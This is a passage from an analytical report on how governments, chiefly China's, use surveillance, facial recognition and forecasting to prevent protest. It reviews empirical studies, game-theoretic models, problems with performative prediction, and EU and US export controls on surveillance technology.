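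It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though the technology caused the trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures that already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model was:

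Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × W + β₃ × (W × AI) + controls

AI is the stock of police facial recognition contracts up to the previous quarter, and W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The economists estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. When the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable, unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock. In a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation larger, it rises by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter less. Weather that would lead to 12 extra events in the first prefecture would lead to about nine in the second.

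The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

### Doubts about the result

Police who bought facial recognition also bought cameras, and a year later they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs. The fall in unrest may therefore be due to the combination of these changes rather than to the software alone.

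The economists tried to rule out some other explanations. Their estimate was almost unchanged when they accounted for past police hiring. They also looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. If efficient local governments had less unrest, these purchases should have predicted less unrest too, but they had no clear effect. But this estimate and the main one are both imprecise, so the difference between them is uncertain. The main tests also don't account for grid workers, informants or internet monitoring, which a worried local government might well expand at the same time.

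The measure of purchases is rough. It counts any security contract with a company on the economists' list of facial recognition firms, which includes Hikvision, a company that also sells ordinary cameras. It also doesn't measure how much police used what they bought.

The measure of unrest has similar problems. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and nearly half were threats, such as to boycott, although the results were similar for all three categories. The count is based on news, so it also falls if journalists report fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. But a local government might buy facial recognition and put pressure on reporters in the same month. People who fear being recognised may also not post photographs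 that would have alerted journalists.

The study is better evidence that facial recognition dampened surges of unrest than that it reduced total unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more facial recognition was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer events per quarter. With all the controls included, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The true effect may be larger, since police bought the most facial recognition where they expected unrest. The evidence on surges is also only moderately strong, because two of the four versions of the main estimate narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

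The data end in 2020, so they do not cover the lockdown protests of November 2022 or the newer proposals to use language models. The main analysis also omits contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police facial recognition contracts in Xinjiang.

Nobody knows what the police did with the technology, which is the most important gap for a reader interested in forecasting. The police may have identified people after a protest, followed known activists, or frightened people merely by having the system. Beraja and colleagues describe AI as a technology of prediction, but they did not test whether police predicted a protest. Their study therefore places police facial recognition, with some doubt, at the fifth level of the scale of evidence, but not protest forecasting.

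### The benefit to AI companies

Unrest also appears to have helped the companies that sold the technology. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, and firms without contracts did not seem to lose out.

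The economists suggest that a police contract gives a company money and access to police data that it can use to develop other products. To check whether any government contract would have the same effect, they compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. In most versions of this test, the police contracts led to more new software than the other contracts did.

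The researchers counted new products and major upgrades, which they describe as small inventions rather than breakthroughs. They inferred each contract's political motive from its timing. If they are right, a protest in one Chinese city can indirectly improve the software available to police in other countries.

### The Golden Shield and public spending

Surveillance may also change how a government deals with discontent. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from Kuran's observation that people under a dictatorship hide what they think. A government that can't identify its radical opponents may spend money on welfare and other public services for everybody. This won't win over the radicals, but it may stop moderate critics from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, it becomes cheaper to harass or arrest them.

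Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafes and stations. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

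This staggered timing allowed Xu to use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that received the system with the change over the same years in places that had not yet received it. If spending rose by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, the estimated effect is ten percentage points. The method assumes that spending in both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. Their similar spending trends before 2005 support this assumption.

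After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent an estimated 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without it. The estimate fell to 3.6% in a more cautious model that accounted for the previous year's spending. Welfare and agriculture spending grew more slowly in these counties than in others. The shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, so Xu argues that police costs alone do not explain it.

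For the second phase, Xu used a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which contained 4,531 usable detentions from 2006 to 2017. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. The increase is proportionally large but amounts to only about 60 people a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, because human rights groups never hear of some detentions.

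This is good evidence that surveillance made repression more targeted, but some of the evidence on public services is weaker. For example, Xu treats crop production as a sign of government support for farming, but a county's grain harvest depends on many other things. The first-phase data also cover only two years after the system was completed. Because Xu measured spending and arrests, the study doesn't show whether protest fell.

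### Officers, fear and habit

Xu argues that digital surveillance needs fewer people than older methods, and Beraja and colleagues' finding that police hiring fell is consistent with this. Pei's estimate of 15 million informants, however, suggests that China still relies heavily on people. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by Han Zhang that may help reconcile these views. Zhang argues that information alone does not prevent protest, because police and grid workers still have to act on it. In the past, governments could rarely tell whether these workers were patrolling and reporting. Digital tools let governments watch the workers as well as the public. The Xinjiang app, for example, scored officials on their tasks.

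Surveillance deters people from protesting only if they know or suspect they are being watched. But authoritarian governments hide much of their digital surveillance and censorship, as Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing*. Surveillance that people don't suspect can still help police find an organiser.

The effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that surveillance in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of disobeying. This finding may not apply to political dissent, because someone who stops fearing a fine may still fear arrest at a protest.

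Xu's data show a similar pattern. By 2017, pilot counties had no more political prisoners on average than other counties. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance. The data fit both explanations, so they don't show whether surveillance succeeded for the state.

### Detentions around sensitive dates

Some preventive repression depends on a simple forecast. People who can't organise openly may still turn out on a well-known anniversary, because each expects others to do the same. Political scientists call such a date a focal point. The authorities know these dates too, and can detain likely participants until the day has passed.

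Sensitive events appear to account for more than 20% of detentions of dissidents in China between 1998 and 2014 (Truex 2019, *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*). These detentions tended to be shorter than others and to rely less on formal criminal procedure, which is consistent with police mainly wanting to keep people off the streets for a few days. Police in the Moscow metro made similar detentions on national holidays in 2022.

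In Truex's study, officials acted because they expected trouble on a particular date, so his result concerns anticipation more directly than the camera studies do. But officials needed only a calendar to make that forecast. The study also measures what the authorities did, so it cannot show how many of the detained dissidents would otherwise have protested.

### Forecasting from social media posts

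*Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) tests forecasting itself. It compares 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a list of large protests, strikes and riots that Radio Free Asia had reported.

People posted much more about unrest on the day before it happened. Users in a prefecture wrote an average of 48 posts containing strike-related words on the day before a strike there, compared with 2.5 on days without one. As a check, the economists looked at coal mine accidents, which nobody should be able to foresee, and found that posts about accidents were no more common than usual on the day before one.

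The economists then tested a simple hypothetical alarm that would go off whenever anyone in a prefecture used one of the relevant words. The test covered 316 prefectures on every day from 2010 to 2012, or 346,020 prefecture-days. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Strikes | Anti-Japan demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 130 | 43 |
| Events flagged a day ahead | 115 | 42 |
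| Prefecture-days flagged | 104,241 | 109,726 |
| Recall | 88% | 98% |
| Precision | 0.11% | 0.04% |

Recall was high, but the alarm went off on about 30% of all prefecture-days. It caught about three times as many strikes as flagging the same number of days at random, which would have caught about 39 of the 130. Fewer than one in 900 of its strike warnings preceded a strike on the list. The true precision is probably somewhat higher, because the list contained only large events. When the economists read the posts from the 100 prefecture-days with the most strike-related messages, they found 23 strikes that were on their list and 14 that were not.

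Qin and colleagues proposed having staff read the flagged posts to remove false alarms. They read the posts from those 100 days in about two hours, so they estimated that checking all the strike warnings would take about 2,080 hours. That is roughly one full-time job for a year, a trivial amount of work for a state monitoring most of China over three years.

The economists did not show, however, that a reader could tell which warnings were right. In a random sample of 1,000 posts containing strike-related words, 178 described a strike already under way and only five described a forthcoming one. Software could detect a surge in angry posts, but a reader would often find no plan in them. The economists chose strikes and anti-Japan demonstrations because censors were less likely to delete posts about them. Their method might be worse at forecasting anti-government protests, because the organisers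 have more reason to be careful.

Qin and colleagues also describe a case in which officials acted on such posts. In 2013, Weibo users in Chengdu called for a demonstration against a chemical project on Saturday 4 May. The city government made that Saturday and Sunday working days and required students to attend school. Only a few hundred people protested, while a similar demonstration in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. The case reaches the fourth level of the scale of evidence, although officials were responding to a public call rather than a statistical forecast. The comparison suggests the measures worked, but the cities may have differed in other ways.

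The Chinese government leaves many posts about protest online, even though they may help people to organise. Qin and colleagues found more than 2.5 million posts containing protest-related words, and no sign that the authorities had closed the accounts that posted them on a large scale. They suggest that only a small share of such posts threatens the government, and that Beijing learns about local problems and dishonest officials from the rest. Of 200 officials who later faced corruption charges, 67 had been the subject of at least one post about corruption two months or more before the authorities acted. Local officials who silence their critics risk drawing more attention from Beijing.

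Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that social media helped protests and strikes spread from city to city between 2009 and 2017, despite censorship. By tolerating posts that warn officials about a strike, the government therefore also risks encouraging workers elsewhere to strike. It may accept this as long as the protests remain small and local, and the 2017 study predicts that social media will lead to more protests of that kind and fewer large ones that threaten the regime.

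### When repression backfires

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares countries using data from the Digital Society Project and suggests that digital repression lowers the risk of protest in dictatorships on average. But digital repression covers much more than surveillance, and it may still make unrest worse in some cases.

The clearest evidence of such a backlash comes from internet shutdowns. A shutdown is an intervention rather than a form of surveillance, but a government may order one after forecasting a protest, as Delhi's authorities did when they suspended mobile service before the October 2026 protest. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak 2019) studied shutdowns in India, where state governments had ordered about half of all those known worldwide. It found that protesters tended to replace peaceful tactics with violent ones. A riot needs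 much less coordination than a peaceful march, which requires many people to agree on a time and a route. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted peaceful protest, but the effect was "highly inconsistent". When the state also used violence during a shutdown, peaceful protest became more likely.

Governments do not choose where to cut the internet at random, which makes shutdowns difficult to study. If a government cuts access because it expects a riot and one follows, the shutdown may not have caused it. Governments may also have political motives. In *Strategic disruptions*, Miner (2025) found that the pattern of shutdowns in India fits a strategy of targeting political opponents, although governments often present shutdowns as neutral safety measures.

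Schiller, an economist at Leibniz University Hannover, avoided part of this problem by comparing subdistricts that the authorities meant to cut off. Some lost their connection, while others kept a signal because they could reach phone masts in neighbouring districts. Riots increased in the areas that lost their connection. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it covers only the number of riots, and a shutdown could produce more small riots while still keeping most people at home.

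People may also respond to repression by calling for more protest. *Exposing State Repression*, a study of posts by Chinese protesters, found that 26.4% of those who mentioned repression also used language meant to mobilise others, compared with 8.6% of those who did not. The police may have made these people more determined, but people who were already determined may have been more likely to clash with the police and write about it.

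Preventive measures may provoke less anger because they often look like ordinary administration. Officials in Chengdu, for example, changed the working week rather than beating protesters. Tertytchnaya's findings on refused permits in Russia are consistent with this. A government with a few days' warning can choose such measures, but one surprised by a protest may be able to respond only with riot police.

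## Measuring repression that leaves no visible protest

When officials prevent a protest quietly, as Chengdu's did by changing the working week, researchers often have nothing to count. Andirin and colleagues therefore look for signs of prevention in the protests that still take place. A government determined to prevent protest will block the ones it can predict, so those that remain will tend to be surprises. If people often march on dates everybody knew in advance, the government is probably letting them.

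### A game between a government and its opposition

The researchers model this idea mathematically as a game in which each side does what is best for it given what it expects the other to do. Chance first determines whether citizens have a grievance. If they do, the opposition can announce a protest openly, plan one in secret or do nothing. An announcement takes no effort, but the government is certain to hear it. The government may miss a protest planned in secret, though such planning takes effort, such as avoiding phones or coordinating several locations.

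The government then receives clues from informants, social media or digital surveillance, and estimates how likely a protest is. It can block the protest, for example by closing a square or cutting off the internet. In the basic version of the game blocking always works, but it has a cost, ρ (the Greek letter rho), because it disrupts business and ties up police. If the government does nothing and a protest takes place, it suffers a loss, L*. When the chance of protest is p, doing nothing costs p × L* on average, so blocking is worthwhile if p × L* is greater than ρ. The government therefore blocks whenever its estimate exceeds this threshold:

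p* = min(ρ/L*, 1)

The "min" caps the threshold at 100%, so a government never blocks a protest if blocking would hurt it at least as much as the protest would. Andirin and colleagues define preventiveness as 1 − p*. If ρ is 1 and L* is 4, the government blocks any protest it considers more than 25% likely, and its preventiveness is 0.75.

Better forecasting software would change the government's estimates of the chance of protest, but not this threshold. With vague clues, a government might put the chance at 5% every day and never act. With better software, it might put the chance at 2% on most days and 80% on a few, and block protests on those few days. Its preventiveness would be 0.75 in both cases, although it would prevent protests only in the second. The measure captures how willing a government is to block protests, not how well it can foresee them. Technology that made blocking easier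 would lower the threshold. If ρ fell from 1 to 0.5, the government would block any protest it considered more than 12.5% likely.

Better software could also discourage the opposition from planning at all. Suppose a protest is worth 10 to the organisers, and a secret plan has a 40% chance of escaping the police. Planning is worthwhile if its burden, on the same scale, is less than 4. If new surveillance halves the chance of escape, the burden must be less than 2, so some groups would give up.

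*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that rulers who use predictive systems can't avoid a tradeoff between false alarms and missed threats. It uses China as its main example of a state that swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. Repressing people who posed no threat can also cause a backlash, which the game would have to include in ρ, the cost of blocking.

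### Why the remaining protests are hard to predict

Andirin and colleagues prove that the game always has an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its plans, and that the government always follows a threshold rule in equilibrium.

Another proposition shows how an outside observer can infer the threshold. If a protest that the government considered 60% likely goes ahead without interference, the government's threshold must be at least 60%, so its preventiveness is at most 0.4. An observer who had all the government's information could find the exact threshold from the highest probability at which the government still let protests go ahead, but one with less information can work out only an upper limit on preventiveness.

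Strong prevention makes the remaining protests hard to predict. If a government blocks every protest it considers more than 25% likely, every protest that takes place must have looked no more than 25% likely beforehand. A forecaster who had the same clues and warned only about the most likely of the days the government left alone would be right at most one time in four. Kuran argued that revolutions come as a surprise because people hide their opinions. In this model, protests are also surprising because the government has already prevented the predictable ones. By the same logic, EMBERS may have done well partly because many Latin American governments let announced marches go ahead.

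Counting protests would not reveal how readily a government prevents them. Suppose a country has protests on half of all days. Its government may block any protest that is much more than 50% likely, while the opposition tries to organise in secret almost every day. The same count could also arise if the government hardly ever blocks protests and the opposition plans one only half the time.

### Penalising only suppression

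The remaining proposition concerns the choice between preventing a protest and suppressing it. In a longer version of the game, a government that fears a revolution can suppress a protest that has begun. L*, the loss the government expects from a protest, includes what it would lose by suppressing it.

Suppose half of all protests would become revolutions unless suppressed, and the government can tell which ones. It suppresses those at a cost of 8 each, so the average protest costs it 4. Foreign governments then impose sanctions on states that shoot protesters, which raises the cost of suppression to 10 and the average cost of a protest to 5. If blocking still costs 1, the threshold falls from 25% to 20%, so penalizing only suppression leads the government to block some protests that it would previously have allowed.

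Conversely, if the cost of prevention rises, more protests begin and the government suppresses some of them. In this example, foreign governments could avoid encouraging prevention by penalising it too, though they would first have to notice it. If their penalties also raised the cost of blocking from 1 to 1.25, the threshold would stay at 25%.

### An index built from security alerts

To measure preventiveness, Andirin and colleagues used alerts from Crisis24, a risk management firm whose clients want to know about trouble before they travel. Its analysts typically required at least two reliable sources before issuing an alert. For each country and month from 2010 to 2019, the index is 0 if the analysts flagged any protest at least a day ahead and 1 otherwise. In the paper's model, the opposition announces a protest only if it knows the government will not block it, so a protest flagged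 in advance is a sign of tolerance. The average country had at least one protest flagged in advance in 32% of months.

The index is an upper limit on preventiveness because it is also 1 in months when nobody wanted to protest or when organisers kept their plans secret. To reduce this overestimate, the researchers trained a forecasting model that added Google searches, news reports and Twitter posts to the analysts' alerts. Monthly changes in the new measures had a correlation of about 0.95 or more with changes in the simple index, so the extra data made little difference. The alerts already contained most of the information these sources had about coming protests.

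The researchers first tested the alerts on natural disasters, which instruments record whether or not journalists report them. Crisis24 mentioned a disaster in 89% of the months when a country had a severe one, compared with 38% for a database of US government travel advisories.

Its coverage of protests was much thinner. The table compares the alerts with lists of protests that academic researchers had compiled.

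| Country and period | Protests on the academic list | Share that Crisis24 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 17 days in 2017–2019 | 460 | 8% |
| Russia outside its two largest cities, one week in 2011 | 84 | 4% |
| China, 2010–2012 | 621 | 2% |
| Chile, 2010–2019 | 31,754 | 1% |

Crisis24 did better in capitals, where it recorded half of the protests on the Iranian list and 12% of those on the Chilean one. The index needs only one advance warning a month, so it can tolerate many omissions. But if Crisis24 misses every announced protest in a month, the index counts the month as fully preventive. Poor coverage of China could look like Chinese repression. The researchers' statistical tests compare each country with itself over time. This removes permanent differences in coverage but not changes in coverage, such as those after a government expels reporters.

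The index could also err in the other direction. The researchers' software takes the date of a protest from the alert's text, and it can count an advance alert as a protest even if no later alert confirms that people turned out. If police stopped a march that Crisis24 had flagged, the index could record the month as tolerant.

### Martial law and emergency rule

A better test of the index is whether it rises when governments are known to have cracked down. Bahrain's government declared martial law in March 2011 after weeks of mass protest, and foreign troops helped it regain control of the streets. The index rose at about that time and fell after martial law ended in June. Protests and clashes continued all year, so the index was measuring something other than the absence of protest. In Thailand, the index showed prevention in some months after martial law formally ended in April 2015. The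 Thai political scientist Thitinan Pongsudhirak said at the time that similar restrictions were still in place.

Andirin and colleagues then combined seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule in six countries. In the six months after a formal declaration, the index rose by an average of 0.15. To see whether this could be chance, they assigned the same episodes to random countries and months 500 times. The increase exceeded about 0.17 in only 2.5% of these trials. The real increase was below that cutoff, so it was not statistically significant.

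When the researchers dated the episodes by what the government did rather than what it declared, the index rose by 0.37, far more than chance would explain. The share of months in which protesters met violence or arrest fell by 0.19, as expected if the government was stopping protests before they began. This is good evidence that the index tracks prevention, but the researchers chose episodes with clear signs of prevention and judged for themselves when repression began and ended.

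### Sanctions and government revenue

The index also made it possible to test whether outsiders react more to suppression than to prevention. Human Rights Watch was about two and a half times as likely to mention violence against protesters, dispersals or arrests in months when a government suppressed a protest. It mentioned preventive tactics, such as restrictions on the press and internet, about a third more often in months of preventive repression. Its coverage was therefore associated with both kinds of repression, but much more strongly with suppression.

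Suppression, but not prevention, also predicted sanctions over human rights or democracy, though the difference between the two estimates is uncertain. The chance that sanctions were announced was about 0.65% after a month with a protest but no sign of repression, and 79% higher, at about 1.2%, after a month with suppression. The researchers warn that a negative correlation between prevention and suppression would not prove that governments substitute one for the other, because something else, such as a change in the opposition's strength, could affect both.

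Governments also did more to prevent protest when they had more money. This is hard to establish from revenue alone, because repression may itself damage the economy. The researchers instead used world prices for each country's commodity exports, such as oil or copper, because most countries can't influence those prices. They weighted each price by the commodity's exports as a share of GDP. If a country's oil exports are worth 40% of its GDP, a rise of roughly 25% in the oil price raises its export price index by about 10%.

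Across 90 countries, a 10% rise in export prices increased government revenue by about 8% and preventiveness by about 4.5 percentage points (95% range 1.4 to 7.7). The effect on preventiveness remained when the researchers left out countries where protest was rare. It seemed larger where the opposition was stronger, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear effect on suppression.

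A government with more revenue has more to lose from a revolution and can better afford to block protests, and either could explain the result. The study does not show what the money bought. Some may have paid for surveillance software, but spending on soldiers and barricades would affect the index in the same way.

### The missing years and the missing software

The data end in December 2019, before the preventive detentions in the Moscow metro, the sale of software for scoring petitioners in Tianjin and the arrival of capable language models. They also don't show which governments used AI. A rise in the index could mean that police had better forecasts, that they feared protest more, or that organisers had switched to encrypted messages, leaving analysts with less to flag.

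Titova and colleagues estimate monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. They try to correct for repression that the state conceals and for protests that people are too afraid to hold, but they offer the Russian estimates as a proof of concept and do not isolate the effect of software.

Counting a specific preventive act, such as refusing a protest permit, is more direct than inferring the government's intentions from an alert. Tertytchnaya used unusually detailed Russian data that distinguish authorised protests from unauthorised ones. A count of refused permits would miss groups that never applied because they expected a refusal.

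### Technology that helps both sides

Because there is so little data on AI, much of the case that technology strengthens prevention is theoretical. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) analysed a game in which technology helps both sides. Phones and social media make it easier for the opposition to organise a protest and for the government to find the organisers. The government decides how much effort to put into prevention, and the opposition how much to put into organising.

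A government spends more on prevention when it expects more organising, but an opposition that expects more prevention organises less because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always increases prevention, since it makes repression cheaper and leads the government to expect a more capable opposition. It could increase or reduce organising.

Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with a simple version in which t is the level of technology. The chance that the government stops the opposition early is t²/(1 + t²). If it fails, the opposition's chance of bringing down the government is t/(1 + t²). The table gives the results for four levels of t, whose units are arbitrary.

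| Technology (t) | Government stops the opposition early | Opposition succeeds if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

The last column is the chance that prevention fails multiplied by the chance that the opposition then succeeds. At low levels, better technology endangers the government because it makes organising easier. Above a level of about 0.58, it protects the government. A researcher who studied only the oppositions that organised would miss much of this effect, because their chance of success is 40% at both level 0.5 and level 2, but far fewer oppositions organise at level 2.

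Prevention also rises if the technology helps only the opposition. A secure messaging app that is useless to the police still gives the government a reason to spend more on stopping organisers. But the app leaves the government worse off, so the government would prefer to ban it. This is consistent with Geedge's advice to Myanmar's military government to block Signal and popular VPNs first.

Dragu and Lupu suggest that a fall in killings and mass arrests may be a misleading sign of progress, since governments have less reason to shoot protesters if nobody manages to protest. They also expect that laws making it harder to prevent protest would reduce prevention and increase organised dissent. Andirin and colleagues' model implies that governments would suppress some of the additional protests. A legal safeguard could then make a country look more violent even as its people became freer to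 protest.

These conclusions come from a simplified model. In Dragu and Lupu's game, prevention never creates new opponents, but Zhang Yuqiao, the elderly Chinese petitioner, began to complain about the police because of how they treated his family. The numbers in the table depend on the formulas chosen, so nobody can use them to tell whether a real country has passed the turning point.

### When a correct forecast looks wrong

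A correct warning counts as a false alarm if the police then stop the protest, which makes it hard for a government to tell whether its forecasting software works. Suppose that, when the police only watch, 15 of a program's 25 warnings are right and it misses five protests, giving it a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. If the police act on every warning and always succeed, the record will contain 25 false alarms and five missed protests. Precision and recall will both fall to zero, making the program look worse than guessing.

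These records also distort the program's forecasts when engineers retrain it on them. If most of its warnings were based on unions' calls to march, the new data contain many such calls and no marches. The retrained program would associate calls to march with quiet days and stop issuing warnings about them. The police would then stay away, and the marches would resume.

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) demonstrated this cycle in a simulation. The paper concerns systems that warn of a bad outcome so that somebody can prevent it, including those used in hospitals and predictive policing. The bad outcome occurred in about half of cases without the system, and in about one in 33 when people used it to act on high-risk cases. When the researchers retrained the system on the improved results, it underestimated the risk,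 so people took less action and bad outcomes became more common again.

Computer scientists call forecasts that change their own outcomes "performative", a term that *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced to machine learning. The problem also arises when the intervention is benign. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong.

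Repeated retraining sometimes settles on a model that fits the data it helps create. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this usually requires outcomes to change smoothly as the model changes. If police do nothing when the forecast chance of a protest is 49% but close a square when it is 51%, outcomes change suddenly, and retraining could keep swinging between too many warnings and too few.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes an extreme case in which no forecast can be right. Any forecast above 50% triggers an action that always prevents the event, and the event always happens otherwise. For example, if the forecast chance of a protest is 80%, the police stop it and its true chance is zero, but if the forecast is 30%, they don't intervene and its true chance is 100%.

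The paper's solution is to make two forecasts, one for if the police act and one for if they don't. Here the correct forecasts are 0% and 100% respectively, and publishing them changes neither. Having both is also more useful to a government, which needs to know what difference its action would make. But on any given day, only the forecast that matches what the police did can be checked.

An evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the system. Boeken and colleagues show that the usual records cannot establish this without a randomised experiment or further data and assumptions. For example, if police tracked how often protests followed warnings that officers ignored, the software would probably look worse than it is, because officers are likely to ignore the warnings they find least convincing.

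An experiment would avoid this bias. If the police received 200 warnings and ignored 20 chosen at random, and protests followed 12 of those, they could estimate the software's precision at 60%, though the small sample would leave a wide margin of error. They would have to let those 12 protests happen, which is a serious drawback for a government that bought the software because it feared protest.

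## Export controls on surveillance tools and chips

A government that wants to anticipate protest may need to buy equipment, software or chips from abroad. Export controls let the supplier's government block the sale. European rules deal mainly with surveillance tools, while the best-known American rules restrict the chips that run large AI models.

### How an export control works

Export controls usually start from a list of products, described by their technical features. Suppose a Swedish company wants to sell a foreign police force a phone interception system that is on the list. The company must apply to a national authority for a licence and state the end user and the system's purpose. The authority can grant or refuse the licence.

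Export control lists go out of date, and companies can design products that fall just outside them, as Nvidia did with its slower chips for China. Governments therefore add catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted product if the buyer is likely to misuse it. Exporters find lists easier to follow, because they know their own products better than they know their customers' plans.

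### The European catch-all

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Its list includes phone interception equipment, systems that analyse traffic across a national internet network, and tools for delivering spyware. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, the surveillance tools on the list are "single-use" products for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have hesitated to list products with common civilian uses because they fear disrupting the trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools.

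Article 5 of the regulation adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It applies to products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" that collect or analyse data from computer or telecommunications systems. If an authority tells an exporter that such a product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

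The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define a product as "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert if people cannot reasonably expect it. Internal repression includes arbitrary detention, and the guidelines name freedom of assembly among the rights that surveillance can violate.

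The exporter must have "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. It must also look for warning signs, such as advertising that promotes covert surveillance or a buyer with close ties to a repressive government. A company that checks thoroughly may lose the sale. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that the catch-all control had seen little use, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. Businesses had asked for concrete examples, but the final guidelines contained no case studies.

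### Applying the rule to protest forecasting

A European company might want to sell a Chinese city's police something like the Tianjin software, which scored how likely each petitioner was to travel to Beijing. The product would not be on the control list, because it neither intercepts communications nor breaks into devices. It would probably fit the definition in Article 5, because its main purpose is to watch people and it analyses records from police computers.

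Whether the surveillance is covert is less clear, because many petitioners know that police watch them. But the guidelines also count surveillance as covert when someone uses a person's data for purposes that person doesn't know about, and few petitioners would know that police were scoring their family relationships. The company could hardly deny knowing the software's purpose, because the procurement document stated it. It would have to notify its national authority, which could still allow the sale.

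A general language model would fall outside the definition even if its seller knew that police planned to use it to rank petitioners, because it was not designed mainly for covert surveillance. But under the guidelines, a complete system that combines monitoring tools with AI could qualify. A company that trained a model on police files and sold it as a tool for finding protest organisers would therefore probably have to notify the authority, but the developer of the original model would not.

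The table applies the same reasoning to other systems. These are readings of the guidelines, not official decisions.

| Product | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet gateway like Geedge's | Needs a licence | The list includes equipment that inspects network traffic |
| Software that scores petitioners | Catch-all probably applies | Its main purpose is to watch people, partly without their knowledge |
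| Facial recognition for metro cameras | Doubtful | The cameras are in plain view |
| General language model | Outside the rule | It has many purposes |
| Program that forecasts protests by city from public posts | Probably outside the rule | It forecasts events, and people know that others can read their posts |

The last row describes a system like EMBERS. The European rule fits software that targets people much better than software that targets events or places, although police can close a square with only a forecast about that place.

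### Licences and refusals

EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, including 233 for telecommunications interception systems. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Refusals made up about 4% of decisions, compared with about 6% in 2023, when governments granted 330 licences and refused 20.

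These figures don't show whether the rule works. A low refusal rate could mean that authorities approve almost anything, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. To judge, an outsider would need to know who bought what.

Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests about surveillance exports to all 27 EU member states. Many answers were incomplete, but *Looking the Other Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) documents exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Between 2018 and 2023, Bulgaria licensed exports to countries likely to use them for repression, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026).

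The organisation blames both the regulation and the way officials apply it. Authorities must consider a buyer's human rights record, but they do not have to refuse a licence if that record is bad. The organisation also argues that the Commission's 2024 guidelines on reporting give the public too little detail to check individual decisions. Its evidence is stronger on which exports were approved than on their effects, since a licence does not show what police did with the equipment. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation by September 2026.

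### American lists and American suppliers

The United States restricts exports of particular products and exports to particular companies. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In October 2019 the department added Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu and five other Chinese technology companies, along with police bodies in Xinjiang, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The listings were still in force in 2025.

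Adding a Chinese company to the US Entity List can make American components harder for it to get, but doesn't stop it from selling to Chinese police. About three years after the United States listed Hikvision, the company sold Tianjin software for scoring petitioners.

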